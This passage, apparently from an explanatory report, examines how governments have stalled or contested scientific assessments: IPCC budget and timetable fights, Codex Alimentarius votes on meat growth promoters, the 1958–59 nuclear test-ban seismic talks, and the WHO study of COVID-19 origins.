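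Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, thought that the blocking governments had "serious and genuine concerns" about equity and that the co-chairs had not engaged enough with their proposals. But she suspected that some of the other complaints, about capacity and holidays falling in the review periods, were cover for unstated motives. Small island states and many of the least developed countries have even less capacity, and they did not raise these problems.

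That comparison is the best evidence that the dispute involves more than workload, but it doesn't show that every objector has the same motive. Saudi Arabia depends on oil revenue and has spent decades trying to weaken the panel's summaries. Kenya has no such record, and its complaint about participation is easier to believe. Such a coalition is hard for the co-chairs to deal with, because a few more weeks of review may satisfy a government that needs the time, but a government that wants the delay will look for another problem.

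### A budget nobody could spend

The panel runs on a trust fund that depends mostly on voluntary contributions, which governments can withhold. By the end of June 2025, the fund had received 1.2 million Swiss francs that year, against spending of 2.9 million. None of that money came from the United States, which has provided 30% of all direct contributions since the panel was founded. Meanwhile, the World Meteorological Organization, one of the panel's two parent bodies, was asking the panel to pay 300,000 francs for administrative help that had previously been free.

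These are small sums for governments, and the fund had started 2025 with a balance of 17.8 million francs. Contributions were falling faster each year, which would eventually have become a problem, but a different financial problem nearly stopped the panel's work at the end of 2026.

Governments have to approve the panel's budget by consensus. Without an approved budget, the secretariat may not spend even the money it has. A budget also has to list the author meetings and approval sessions it will pay for, so it is hard to write one without implying a schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session reports that some countries objected to budget proposals because these seemed to favour a particular timetable. The Addis Ababa meeting therefore ended without a budget for 2027 or for the rest of the cycle.

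Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and an author of the physical science report, wrote that "the danger was real". If governments had not agreed by the end of December, the secretariat could not have paid for its everyday work, in-person author meetings or another plenary to settle the matter. By objecting to the budget, a government could have done in a month, at no expense to itself, what a shortfall in contributions would take years to do.

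The secretariat called an online session for early December. More than 30 African countries wrote beforehand to warn that unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable rooms would make it hard for them to take part. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to join. His account supports what Kenya and others have been saying about participation, and it means that most African countries had no say in how the panel resolved its emergency.

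The meeting ended early on 4 December with agreement on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea described as a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice". An IPCC press release quoted him praising the "constructive tone" and said that the panel could continue its work on all planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard told the French newspaper Le Figaro that the press release was "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

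Neither side can have wanted the panel to shut down. Governments that favour early reports need it to produce them, and closing the secretariat would have defeated the purpose of India's or Kenya's request for more time. That is probably why they could agree on a year's funding but not on a date. Because the funding covers only a year, governments will be able to bargain over the budget again in 2027.

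### A report without its summary

Governments stopped another assessment at a later stage. UNEP's seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, written by 287 scientists from 82 countries, attributed climate change, the loss of nature and pollution to unsustainable consumption and production. It called for a rapid move away from fossil fuels and their subsidies. At the end of October 2025, government representatives met the authors in Nairobi to approve its summary but failed to agree on one.

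Robert Watson, a British scientist who co-chaired the assessment and had earlier chaired the IPCC, told the BBC that a small number of countries had "hijacked the process". He said the United States did not attend the negotiations and joined by teleconference at the very end to state that it could not agree with most of the report. Watson took this to mean everything in it about climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. The Guardian reported that Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia and Turkey also objected strongly. Besides disputing the material on fossil fuels, governments objected to references to plastics and to eating less meat.

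The scientists refused to weaken their findings to get governments to approve a summary. UNEP published the full report without an approved summary in December 2025, during the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi.

In Berlin in 2014, the scientists writing the climate summary had faced a similar choice and accepted heavy deletions to save the rest. In Nairobi the authors kept all their findings and lost the governments' endorsement. The Nairobi outcome is clearly better for a reader who only wants to know what the scientists think, but worse for a minister who wants to hold another government to the findings, since no government agreed to any of them. The governments that refused also avoided what bargaining usually requires, which is proposing wording that authors can check against the evidence and accepting some unwelcome sentences in return for changes to others.

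The American approach resembles Mohammad Al Sabban's boycott of the overnight meeting in Madrid in 1995, but the United States went further. Al Sabban returned to the plenary and argued about particular words. When a delegation stays away all week and then rejects most of a document, the authors cannot satisfy it by revising particular passages.

### "Note" or "welcome"?

Governments can stall a report even after they have all approved its summary, when it reaches the body that requested it. In 2015 the Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The panel delivered it in October 2018, after Saudi Arabia dropped a final objection so that it would not be named in a footnote. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, a committee on scientific advice had to agree on how to respond to the report.

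Small island states and most other countries wanted the committee to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The US State Department said it was willing to thank the scientists, but that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement". This matched the reservation it had placed in the IPCC's minutes in October.

The choice of verb would not change the science, but UN conferences use these verbs to show roughly how much they approve of a report, and delegates quote them for years. Noting a report only records that it exists. If a conference has welcomed the report, a country can cite that decision when it asks others to cut emissions faster.

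The committee also worked by consensus, so four governments could block a conclusion. Under the conference's rules, the chair then had to move the unfinished item to the next session. As a result, the committee adopted neither the text that most countries wanted nor the weaker version that the four would have accepted.

Ministers found a way around the problem in the second week. The conference's final decision welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited governments to use it. Supporters could point to the word "welcomes", while the four could say they had welcomed only the fact that the report was finished on time. When the item came up again in Bonn in June 2019, delegates closed it with a short text that thanked the scientists.

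The four governments gained little. They had not changed the report, and the dispute made news around the world, which probably brought the report more readers than a routine welcome would have. Still, the sense of ownership that approval is supposed to create had been too weak to get governments to agree on the word "welcome".

### Leaving the room

The United States had been pulling back from the IPCC's work before it announced its departure. It stayed away from the Hangzhou session in early 2025, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, and it gave nothing to the panel's trust fund in the first half of that year. In a memorandum on 7 January 2026, the White House directed government agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations that it considered contrary to American interests, including the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES and the UN climate convention. The administration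 has also opposed the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

A government that leaves an assessment loses most of its influence over the text, because under a consensus rule its power comes from being present and withholding agreement. American delegates were among the most active speakers when governments approved the summaries of the sixth assessment. If the United States is absent when governments approve the next ones, it will have no say on the wording, and the remaining governments can reach consensus without it.

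A departing government can still hurt an assessment by withdrawing its funding. But the United States had stopped paying while it was still a member, so leaving added little financial pressure. A government may gain more by threatening to leave than by leaving, because other governments might soften a text to keep a major funder but have no reason to make concessions to one that has left.

Like the United States, Saudi Arabia dislikes the findings, but it has not withdrawn. It has attended since 1990 and uses the rules to slow the work or change the wording. For nearly three years, it has helped prevent agreement on a timetable for the seventh assessment, at little more than the cost of sending a delegation. The American withdrawal has not by itself altered any finding or delayed any report. It may do more damage outside the panel, because a government that had no part in approving a summary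 has a simple reason to ignore it.

The most effective position may be the one the United States took in Nairobi in 2025, when it could still object but stayed out of the negotiations. Formal withdrawal gives up the right to object, but a later administration could regain it by sending a delegation to the next session, since the IPCC is open to every member of the UN and the World Meteorological Organization. American scientists can meanwhile still serve as authors, because they do not need their government's nomination.

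## Have governments also resisted findings that something is safe?

Governments have also resisted findings of safety, most persistently in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies (FAO and WHO) set up in 1963 to write international food standards. European governments have opposed its limits for residues of growth-promoting drugs in meat and milk since at least 1991, often while accepting that the residues were safe to eat.

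Codex separates the roles of scientists and governments more than the IPCC does. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists, assesses whether residues of a drug are safe and recommends limits. Governments decide whether to adopt those limits as Codex standards, but they do not edit the assessment.

### From a safety test to a residue limit

JECFA starts with the highest dose that caused no harmful effect in the most relevant study, usually one on animals. It divides that dose by a safety factor, typically 100, which allows a factor of ten for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the animals and another ten for differences in sensitivity among people. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk.

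The experts then look at how much of the drug remains in each tissue when farmers use it as directed, and propose a maximum residue limit for each. Finally, they check that someone who eats a lot of meat and offal would stay within the acceptable daily intake. For ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, that intake is 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms. 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* gives the limits used here:

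| Tissue | Assumed daily portion | Limit per kilogram | Most a person would eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 g | 10 micrograms | 3 micrograms |
| Liver | 100 g | 40 micrograms | 4 micrograms |
| Kidney | 50 g | 90 micrograms | 4.5 micrograms |

These portions contain at most 11.5 micrograms of the drug, and fat adds little. JECFA raises the total to account for substances the drug turns into inside the animal, and the result must still be below 60 micrograms.

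A Codex committee on veterinary drugs considers JECFA's recommendations, and the full Commission makes the final decision at Step 8 of its procedure. The Commission prefers consensus, but its rules allow a simple majority of the votes cast to adopt a standard. Codex standards are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules in force since January 1995, a country that follows them is presumed to comply, while one with stricter standards must justify them scientifically. A Codex limit therefore makes it easier for meat exporters to challenge another country's ban, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* points out.

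### Beef hormones, 1991 and 1995

In July 1991 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for four hormones that make cattle grow faster: estradiol, progesterone, testosterone and zeranol. The European Economic Community had banned their use for this purpose. According to the Commission's session report (1991), the Dutch delegate, speaking for the Community's members, objected in principle to setting limits for a practice that the Community prohibited, but did not object to JECFA's evaluation. Supporters of the limits replied that any country could keep its ban whatever Codex decided, and that traders needed limits anyway because vets used the same hormones as medicines.

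Governments rejected the limits by 27 votes to 12, with 9 abstentions. Only ten of the 27 votes against came from the Community. Finland, Norway and Sweden did not allow hormones for growth promotion either, citing consumer concerns and the lack of a demonstrated need, but they accepted JECFA's evaluation and voted for the limits.

The proposal came back in July 1995 with a fifth hormone added. Spain, on behalf of the European Union, moved to postpone the decision until after a conference the European Community was organising on the subject. The motion failed by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report records that the Community's observer protested, saying that secrecy contradicted the Commission's promises of transparency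 and that the Community might rethink its participation. Several European delegations, including Spain's, dissociated themselves from the threat, and Britain dissociated itself from the whole statement.

Because the ballot was secret, we cannot know who changed sides, but the open vote on postponement gives some indication. China, Hungary, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Tanzania had opposed the limits in 1991 and now opposed a delay. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland moved in the other direction. In 1991 they could vote for a limit with little risk to their own bans, but by 1995 the same vote would have given exporters a legal argument against those bans. This probably explains some of the change, although Finland and Sweden had also just joined the EU.

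Thomas (2006), in *The Impacts and Implications of Post-1995 Linkages Between the Codex Alimentarius Commission, and the WTO*, argues that the link to trade law politicised Codex and led to deadlock. The Nordic and Swiss votes fit this argument. But the 1991 vote was already political before the WTO existed, and delegates knew then that trade negotiators planned to rely on Codex.

At the 1995 session the Commission also adopted four principles on the role of science. They require standards to rest on sound scientific evidence, but allow Codex to consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to health and fair trade. The fourth lets a government that agrees on the level of health protection needed, but objects on other grounds, decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption. The EU's members wanted the fourth principle deleted and opposed the decision to keep it.

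### A milk hormone that never got its standard

Bovine somatotropin (BST) is a hormone that increases cows' milk yield. Synthetic BST came up at the same 1995 session, and this time the European motion to postpone passed by 33 votes to 31, with 6 abstentions, although Britain voted against its European partners.

JECFA had found the margin of safety so wide that it listed both the acceptable intake and the residue limit as "not specified", meaning that no number was necessary. It reaffirmed this in two later evaluations. The standard that governments were unable to adopt would therefore have placed no limit on residues.

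In 1999 the Codex Commission again set aside the proposed standard for the hormone because, Third World Network reported, a vote would have been too close. Codex had only failed to agree on a standard, but a press release by an American public health professor (Epstein 1999) said it had "ruled unanimously" in favour of Europe's moratorium on the hormone.

By the July 2015 session, the draft had been at Step 8, the last step, for twenty years. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) describes a two-day debate, after which the Commission recognised JECFA's work as a "sound scientific basis" but still held the draft back for lack of consensus. Brazil and Cuba asked for a deadline, but the secretariat said that Codex had no guidance on drafts stuck at that step. The makers of animal medicines were fairly satisfied. Their association, HealthforAnimals, took the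 outcome to mean that JECFA's conclusions stood (*Codex Alimentarius Advances Food Safety Standards for Animal Health*, 2015).

No later session appears to have settled the matter. In July 2026 the Commission adopted new limits for drugs in camel meat and milk, but Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Codex Alimentarius* mentions no decision on BST or any growth promoter in its account of the session.

### Ractopamine and zilpaterol

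The ractopamine limits reached the final step in 2010, but governments could not agree on them that year or in 2011. A group convened to find a compromise failed. The report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2011) records an EU complaint that the process had not always been neutral or transparent. American officials said they were "extremely disappointed" and blamed political considerations in a statement from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

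In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot, which the Community's observer had condemned in 1995. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) lists three successive votes: 92 to 41 for secrecy, 68 to 64 to proceed, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Seven governments abstained from the last vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

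At the same session, the Commission had to decide whether JECFA should even evaluate zilpaterol, a related drug that makes cattle put on muscle. The EU and others argued that an evaluation would waste money because the EU would block consensus on any resulting limits. The United States replied that governments should not prejudge a substance before the experts had assessed it. FAO's legal counsel advised that substances meeting the usual criteria had always gone on the list for evaluation, and the Commission added zilpaterol.

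JECFA found no evidence that residues within its recommended limits would harm consumers. In November 2022, governments voted to advance the limits only as far as Step 5, and in a second vote they refused to change the rules to allow final adoption at that session (University of Reading, 2022). Over the following year, the Commission's chair, Steve Wearne, consulted nearly 90 members without finding a compromise.

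Leprêtre (2024), a food regulation specialist, describes the final debate in Rome in November 2023. Governments agreed almost unanimously that JECFA's assessment was sound. Britain, with Chinese support, proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement. Some delegates feared that this would create "second class standards", and others pointed out that trade always requires agreement. The Commission then voted by 86 to 51 to advance the limits to the final step and by 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time. In its announcement, reproduced in *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Jukes, 2023), Codex considered the debate closed unless new data emerged.

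The majority was much larger than it had been for ractopamine. Some developing countries that did not permit zilpaterol themselves wanted a limit they could use to check imported meat, while others hoped to use the drug or export meat produced with it. The EU, China, Thailand and Norway remained opposed.

### Why did they object?

Trade interests influenced both sides. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted to sell meat from treated animals, and Codex limits would help them do so. The EU had a commercial reason to oppose the limits, because its farmers could not legally use the drugs and cheaper imports produced with them would have put those farmers at a disadvantage. But protecting farmers is unlikely to have been the EU's only motive, since it had already denied them a useful drug. Respect for public opinion would have led to the same vote as protectionism, so the two motives are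 hard to separate.

Governments sometimes openly cited consumer opinion as a reason for their opposition, as the Nordic countries did in 1991. The USDA's delegates thought it was also the main reason for opposition to ractopamine, though they were not neutral observers.

In the debates on BST, opponents raised animal health and welfare, which the Americans considered outside Codex's mandate. Opponents also raised antibiotic resistance, which is harder to dismiss. If treated cows get more udder infections, farmers may give them more antibiotics, and resistant bacteria can then spread to people. Widespread use of the hormone could therefore harm public health even if the milk is safe to drink. JECFA considered antibiotic use in its latest evaluation, but opponents in 2015 still saw gaps in the data.

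The EU's case against ractopamine was the most directly scientific. The Cattle Site's *EU Stands Firm on Ractopamine after Codex Decision* (2012) reports that the EU said it could not rule out health risks because its risk assessment body, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), had concluded that there was too little data to propose any limits. EFSA mainly objected that JECFA had derived its safe dose from a very small study of the drug's effects on human volunteers' hearts. The objection is serious because an error in that dose carries through to every later step of the calculation. JECFA evaluated the drug several times without changing its conclusion.

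Thailand accepted the zilpaterol limits for muscle, liver and kidney, but said they would not protect people in countries where other organs are commonly eaten. Ractopamine had a similar gap, because JECFA had not finished its work on lungs when governments voted.

Codex can send such doubts back to the experts. In March 2026, after members raised safety concerns about fumagillin, a drug used in fish and honey production, the veterinary drugs committee held back the drug's limits until JECFA had re-evaluated it, according to FAO's *CCRVDF28 / A productive session sees MRLs, extrapolations and a guidance document forwarded*. Concern about the data does much less to explain the EU's attempt in 2012 to stop JECFA from evaluating zilpaterol, because the evaluation was the obvious way to address that concern.

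### What did the votes settle?

Voting let Codex adopt a standard when consensus had failed, but Europe continued to ban the meat. In October 1995, a British minister told parliament that the new hormone limits were not binding and that the Community's ban, in force since 1988, also covered imports (Hansard, 1995). The United States challenged the ban at the WTO and won before a panel, which reported two years after the Codex vote (WTO, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, 1997), but the EU kept its ban. After the ractopamine vote, EU farm ministers deplored the use of a simple majority and restated their prohibition on growth promoters, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012).

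A narrow majority is also a poor indication of what the world's governments think. Only 48 of the Commission's 138 members voted on hormones in 1991, and 69 governments did in 1995, so attendance may have affected the results as much as persuasion did. Neither result was a judgement on JECFA's science, which opponents had accepted in 1991. Even the United States, after winning in 2012, said that voting should be a rare exception to consensus.

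The Commission avoided a close vote on BST and left each country to its own rules. By 2015 the hormone was registered in 21 countries, where farmers could go on using it without a Codex standard.

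## What happened when military rivals, or a state holding the evidence, had to agree on a finding?

Governments negotiating an IPCC summary mostly argue about published research. In the two cases below, governments disputed or withheld the evidence itself. In August 1958, Soviet and Western scientists agreed that a ban on nuclear tests could be verified, but within a year and a half they could not agree on how to interpret seismograph records. In 2021, a joint team from WHO and China called a laboratory origin of COVID-19 "extremely unlikely", although China held most of the records that could have been used to test the claim.

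### A technical conference with a political purpose

Since 1946 the United States had insisted on a working control system before any agreement on nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. By 1957 both saw a ban on testing as a manageable first step. The historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic but accepted in May 1958. Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

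The selection of the American experts was political, although John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told reporters that they would need no political guidance. One of the three leading delegates opposed a test ban, one moderately favoured it, and the chairman, the physicist James Fisk, was considered neutral. Within the US government, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a ban, while the president's science advisers thought it would preserve an American technical lead, according to a declassified document in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

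The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, as a full member. The American diplomats in Geneva were junior advisers, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Explosions in the air or the ocean were fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. An underground explosion traps its debris in the rock, so distant observers must rely only on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

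The experts' best clue was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every seismograph should record a push first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so stations in some directions record a pull first. A clear initial pull shows that an event was natural. But if the event is weak or the station is far away, the first movement is lost in the ground's background vibration. An observer may then take the next swing, which goes the opposite way, for the first, and mistake an explosion for an earthquake.

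To guard against this, the Western scientists wanted at least five stations to receive a clear signal from any event. That required closely spaced stations, and the smaller the explosion, the closer they had to be. The experts had only one underground explosion from which to calculate the spacing, an American test in September 1957 called Rainier, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

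### How the network got its size

Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. He had apparently spaced them according to the range of sound waves, which is longer than the useful range of seismic waves. Two Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that the world would need about 650 posts to reliably identify one-kiloton explosions. Many of those would have been on Soviet territory, and Fedorov made clear that his government would refuse them.

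The British physicist William Penney then presented a Western compromise that reduced the number of posts by raising the threshold to about five kilotons. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account, adds that the Soviet design for this threshold had 130 posts, and that the Soviets accepted the higher Western figure shortly before the talks ended.

| Proposal | Control posts | Intended or estimated performance underground |
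|---|---|---|
| First Soviet proposal | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, would identify 5% of one-kiloton and 50% of five-kiloton explosions |
| Brown and Latter's calculation | About 650 | Would identify 90% of one-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed network | 160–170 on land, about 10 on ships | Would recognise about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion |

The agreed network would still leave 20 to 100 events a year that might be explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, and each search could cover 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

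The experts could use seismology to work out how many posts a given threshold required, but the choice of threshold depended on how large a secret test a country was prepared to risk missing. Fisk suggested a report that listed all three systems with their strengths and weaknesses, which would have left the choice to governments. Fedorov would agree only to a report with a single system, because that would commit governments further. Fisk tried desperately to find out whether Washington considered the five-kiloton system an acceptable risk, but got no answer. The scientists adopted it anyway, so their technical report included a political decision the American government had not made.

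The United States wanted monitoring posts in China because the Soviet Union, China's ally, might test there in secret. But the United States did not recognise the Chinese government and forbade its own experts to mention the country, so they had to ask for a "worldwide" system instead.

Throughout the conference, Soviet scientists presented nuclear explosions as easy to detect. When measurements conflicted with his theory, the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said the measurements must be faulty. Some American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviets planned to test in secret while a ban kept the West from testing. Scoville thought the conference had refuted this, because the Soviets pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which a country planning to cheat would not want. He thought they were trying to limit the number of foreign observers, flights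 and inspections on their territory. They nevertheless accepted 15 to 20 monitoring posts with about 30 staff each, some air sampling over their country with foreign observers on board, and the principle of inspection.

The bargaining had produced a network that was better than the Soviet one and cost much less than the 650-post version. The experts concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Eisenhower called this "a most important conclusion", especially because Soviet experts shared it. He offered to open treaty negotiations and to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October.

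### New tests and a very large hole

The United States kept testing until the day before the negotiations opened. Two of its last underground explosions, Logan (about five kilotons) and Blanca (about 20 kilotons), gave seismologists much better data than Rainier had, and the data revealed two mistakes.

The experts had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. Seven nearby stations had given unusually high readings, and the analysts had left out three others that had not recorded the explosion at all. They now lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, even this small correction meant that many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given size. The new data also showed that the first movement had to be three times, not twice, as strong as the background vibration to be readable.

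American scientists estimated that the agreed network could identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Keeping the five-kiloton threshold would leave at least ten times as many unidentified events each year as the experts had thought.

The American delegation presented these results in Geneva on 5 January 1959 but proposed no response, apparently because the agencies in Washington could not have agreed on a reasonable one. Tsarapkin, who now led the Soviet negotiators, refused to have the results studied and accused the West of wanting ten times as many inspections.

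His suspicion was understandable. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, from December 1958, records the view that it would look much better to the public if the talks broke down over controls than over the link between a test ban and wider disarmament. But the results were real, and the government could hardly have hidden them. Many of the seismograms were publicly available, and Jacobson and Stein think opponents of a ban would have leaked the rest. By one account, Eisenhower was furious when he heard the news.

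The physicist Edward Teller, who distrusted the Soviet Union and opposed a test ban, then added a more serious problem. He asked colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find ways of cheating on a ban. They considered setting off a bomb inside a giant porous eggshell, or in a container that expanded like a lung. Albert Latter of RAND suggested a more practical method, using a very large underground cavity. If the cavity is big enough for the explosion, the surrounding rock flexes under the pressure and springs back, and the seismic waves that escape are much weaker. Latter calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one.

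Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, had told the 1958 conference that muffling of this kind was impossible. When he saw Latter's work in January 1959, he accepted it.

The government kept the theory secret for most of that year, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to evade controls. The secrecy distorted the American debate, because scientists who were mainly worried about cavities could argue in public only about the Nevada data, and supporters of a ban could not answer the cavity objection without knowing about it.

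### Three delegations, three statements

The Soviet Union resisted holding another technical meeting until November 1959. Fedorov and Fisk again led their delegations. Judging by their conduct, the Soviet scientists had orders not to accept anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. The Americans had no such orders, but they wanted to lower the estimate of what the network could do and were deliberately cautious in interpreting the data.

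The delegations first argued about instruments. Fedorov's side called the Nevada data irrelevant because the American seismographs did not match the 1958 specifications. The Russian and English texts of those specifications turned out to differ. The Americans quickly built a seismograph that followed the Soviet reading and installed it in Oklahoma beside one like their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours. The Soviet version was clearly worse at showing the first movement, but the Soviet scientists did not change their position.

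They also disagreed about which measurements to use. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude two Californian stations with unusually low readings and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where he considered the signals unreliable. John Tukey, an American mathematician, said that almost any other statistician would find this very peculiar.

The choice of data led to different formulas for an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* as a function of its yield *Y* in kilotons. The American formula was *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviet one was *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

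| Yield | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

The formulas almost agree for large explosions but diverge for the small ones that a cheating state would be most likely to hide. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised the figure to 25,000, and the Soviets lowered it to 3,000.

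Bethe and Latter presented the cavity theory together. Bethe later said that doing so had "deeply embarrassed" him because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on a huge scale. Fedorov at first would not discuss the theory, and one of his colleagues suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice, whereas Barth describes only a rejection.

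The group finished on 18 December with a brief procedural report and four annexes. The delegations agreed on one annex, about better instruments, and each wrote one of the other three on its own. Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity, and Eisenhower complained of "politically guided" Soviet experts.

### Which revisions were sound?

The correction to Rainier was scientifically sound, because leaving out stations that recorded nothing makes an explosion look stronger than it was, and three tests are a better basis for a formula than one. The stricter requirement for reading the first movement was also sound, and some scientists had always thought the old one too lax.

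The cavity theory shows that politically motivated research can still be right. Teller wanted to discredit the control system, but Latter's argument convinced Bethe, who had a public position and an earlier calculation to defend. The Soviet scientists were entitled to ask for a practical test, because at that point there had been only small British trials with TNT. The United States had not tried the method with a nuclear explosion by September 1965.

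The American estimates of how many earthquakes would look suspicious were much weaker. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the American delegates, told Congress in 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty in applying these records to the Soviet Union was larger than the effect of the new test data, and he thought his country had probably made too much of the issue. The British delegation had also declined to support the Americans on this point, though it agreed with most of their other conclusions.

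By the summer of 1962, better records had proved Panofsky right. American scientists reduced their estimates of the number of shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union from about 100 to 40 at or above magnitude 4.75, and from about 600 to 170 at or above magnitude 4. The old figures came from records made in 1932 and 1936.

The Soviet objections to the instruments served the Soviet side, since the Oklahoma comparison had already answered them. The exclusion of inconvenient readings probably did too, though the Soviet scientists may have believed it was justified. Barth found no evidence in the transcripts that they thought their arguments were scientifically unjustifiable. He also points out that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. When there is so little data, an honest scientist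 can usually find a defensible interpretation that suits his government.

The negotiators never again agreed on a finding about underground tests. In 1962, the Americans declined to propose another joint technical group because they doubted that scientists in such a group could stay out of politics. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where countries could detect most violations from outside each other's territory, but it left underground testing legal.

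### "Extremely unlikely"

The joint study of COVID-19's origins had to rely on evidence in China. In early 2021, 17 Chinese experts and 17 from other countries completed a four-week mission to Wuhan, where the disease first appeared (UN News, 2021). Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international members, told a press conference there on 9 February that the virus had most probably reached people through an intermediate animal. He called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" and said it needed no further study, according to Fortune's *The WHO rejects lab theory* (2021).

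The team's March report kept the phrase. It rated as "possible" the theory that the virus had entered China on frozen imports, which would place its origin abroad. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not believe the assessment had been "extensive enough" and asked for fuller data sharing in future. Fortune (2021) reported that the United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries criticised the study in a joint statement.

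Ben Embarek later told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that the two sides did not agree on whether to mention a laboratory until 48 hours before the mission ended, and that the Chinese members had at first wanted no mention of one (Forsyth, *How China tried to suppress the lab leak investigation*). They accepted a mention on condition that the team would not recommend further studies of the laboratory hypothesis, the International Business Times reported. TV2 also showed footage of a January call in which Ben Embarek expressed concern about safety at another Wuhan laboratory, close to the market linked to the first cases (infonews.ca).

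This is the recollection of one participant, who had announced the finding himself. WHO told the South China Morning Post that he had given the interviews in March and April, and that they contained nothing new and no change of position. But his account of the condition fits what he told reporters in February, that the laboratory theory needed no more research.

If he is right, the Chinese members agreed to mention the laboratory in exchange for a promise not to recommend further studies of it. Such a promise affects whether research happens at all, whereas IPCC delegates make similar trades over wording but leave the underlying research available for anyone to consult.

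### The data that never came

WHO then appointed a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), with 27 members from many countries. Its findings did not require agreement between a Chinese half and a foreign half. After almost three and a half years, it delivered WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, dated 27 June 2025.

The group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had come from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But WHO listed three kinds of information that it had requested from China and never received:

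- hundreds of genetic sequences from people infected early in the pandemic
- more detail about the animals sold at markets in Wuhan
- records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories

Marietjie Venter, who chaired the group, said that a laboratory leak "could not be investigated or excluded", TerraDaily reported. One member resigned in the week of publication, and three others asked to have their names removed. In a later *Nature* article, carried in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members repeated that there could be no certainty until the requests were met.

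The missing records make "the available evidence" a biased sample. Finding little sign of a laboratory accident means less when investigators have not seen the laboratories' records. But China's withholding of those records does not point to a leak either, because it also withheld details about market animals that might have supported a market origin. A government may want to hide embarrassing information without knowing what it would prove.

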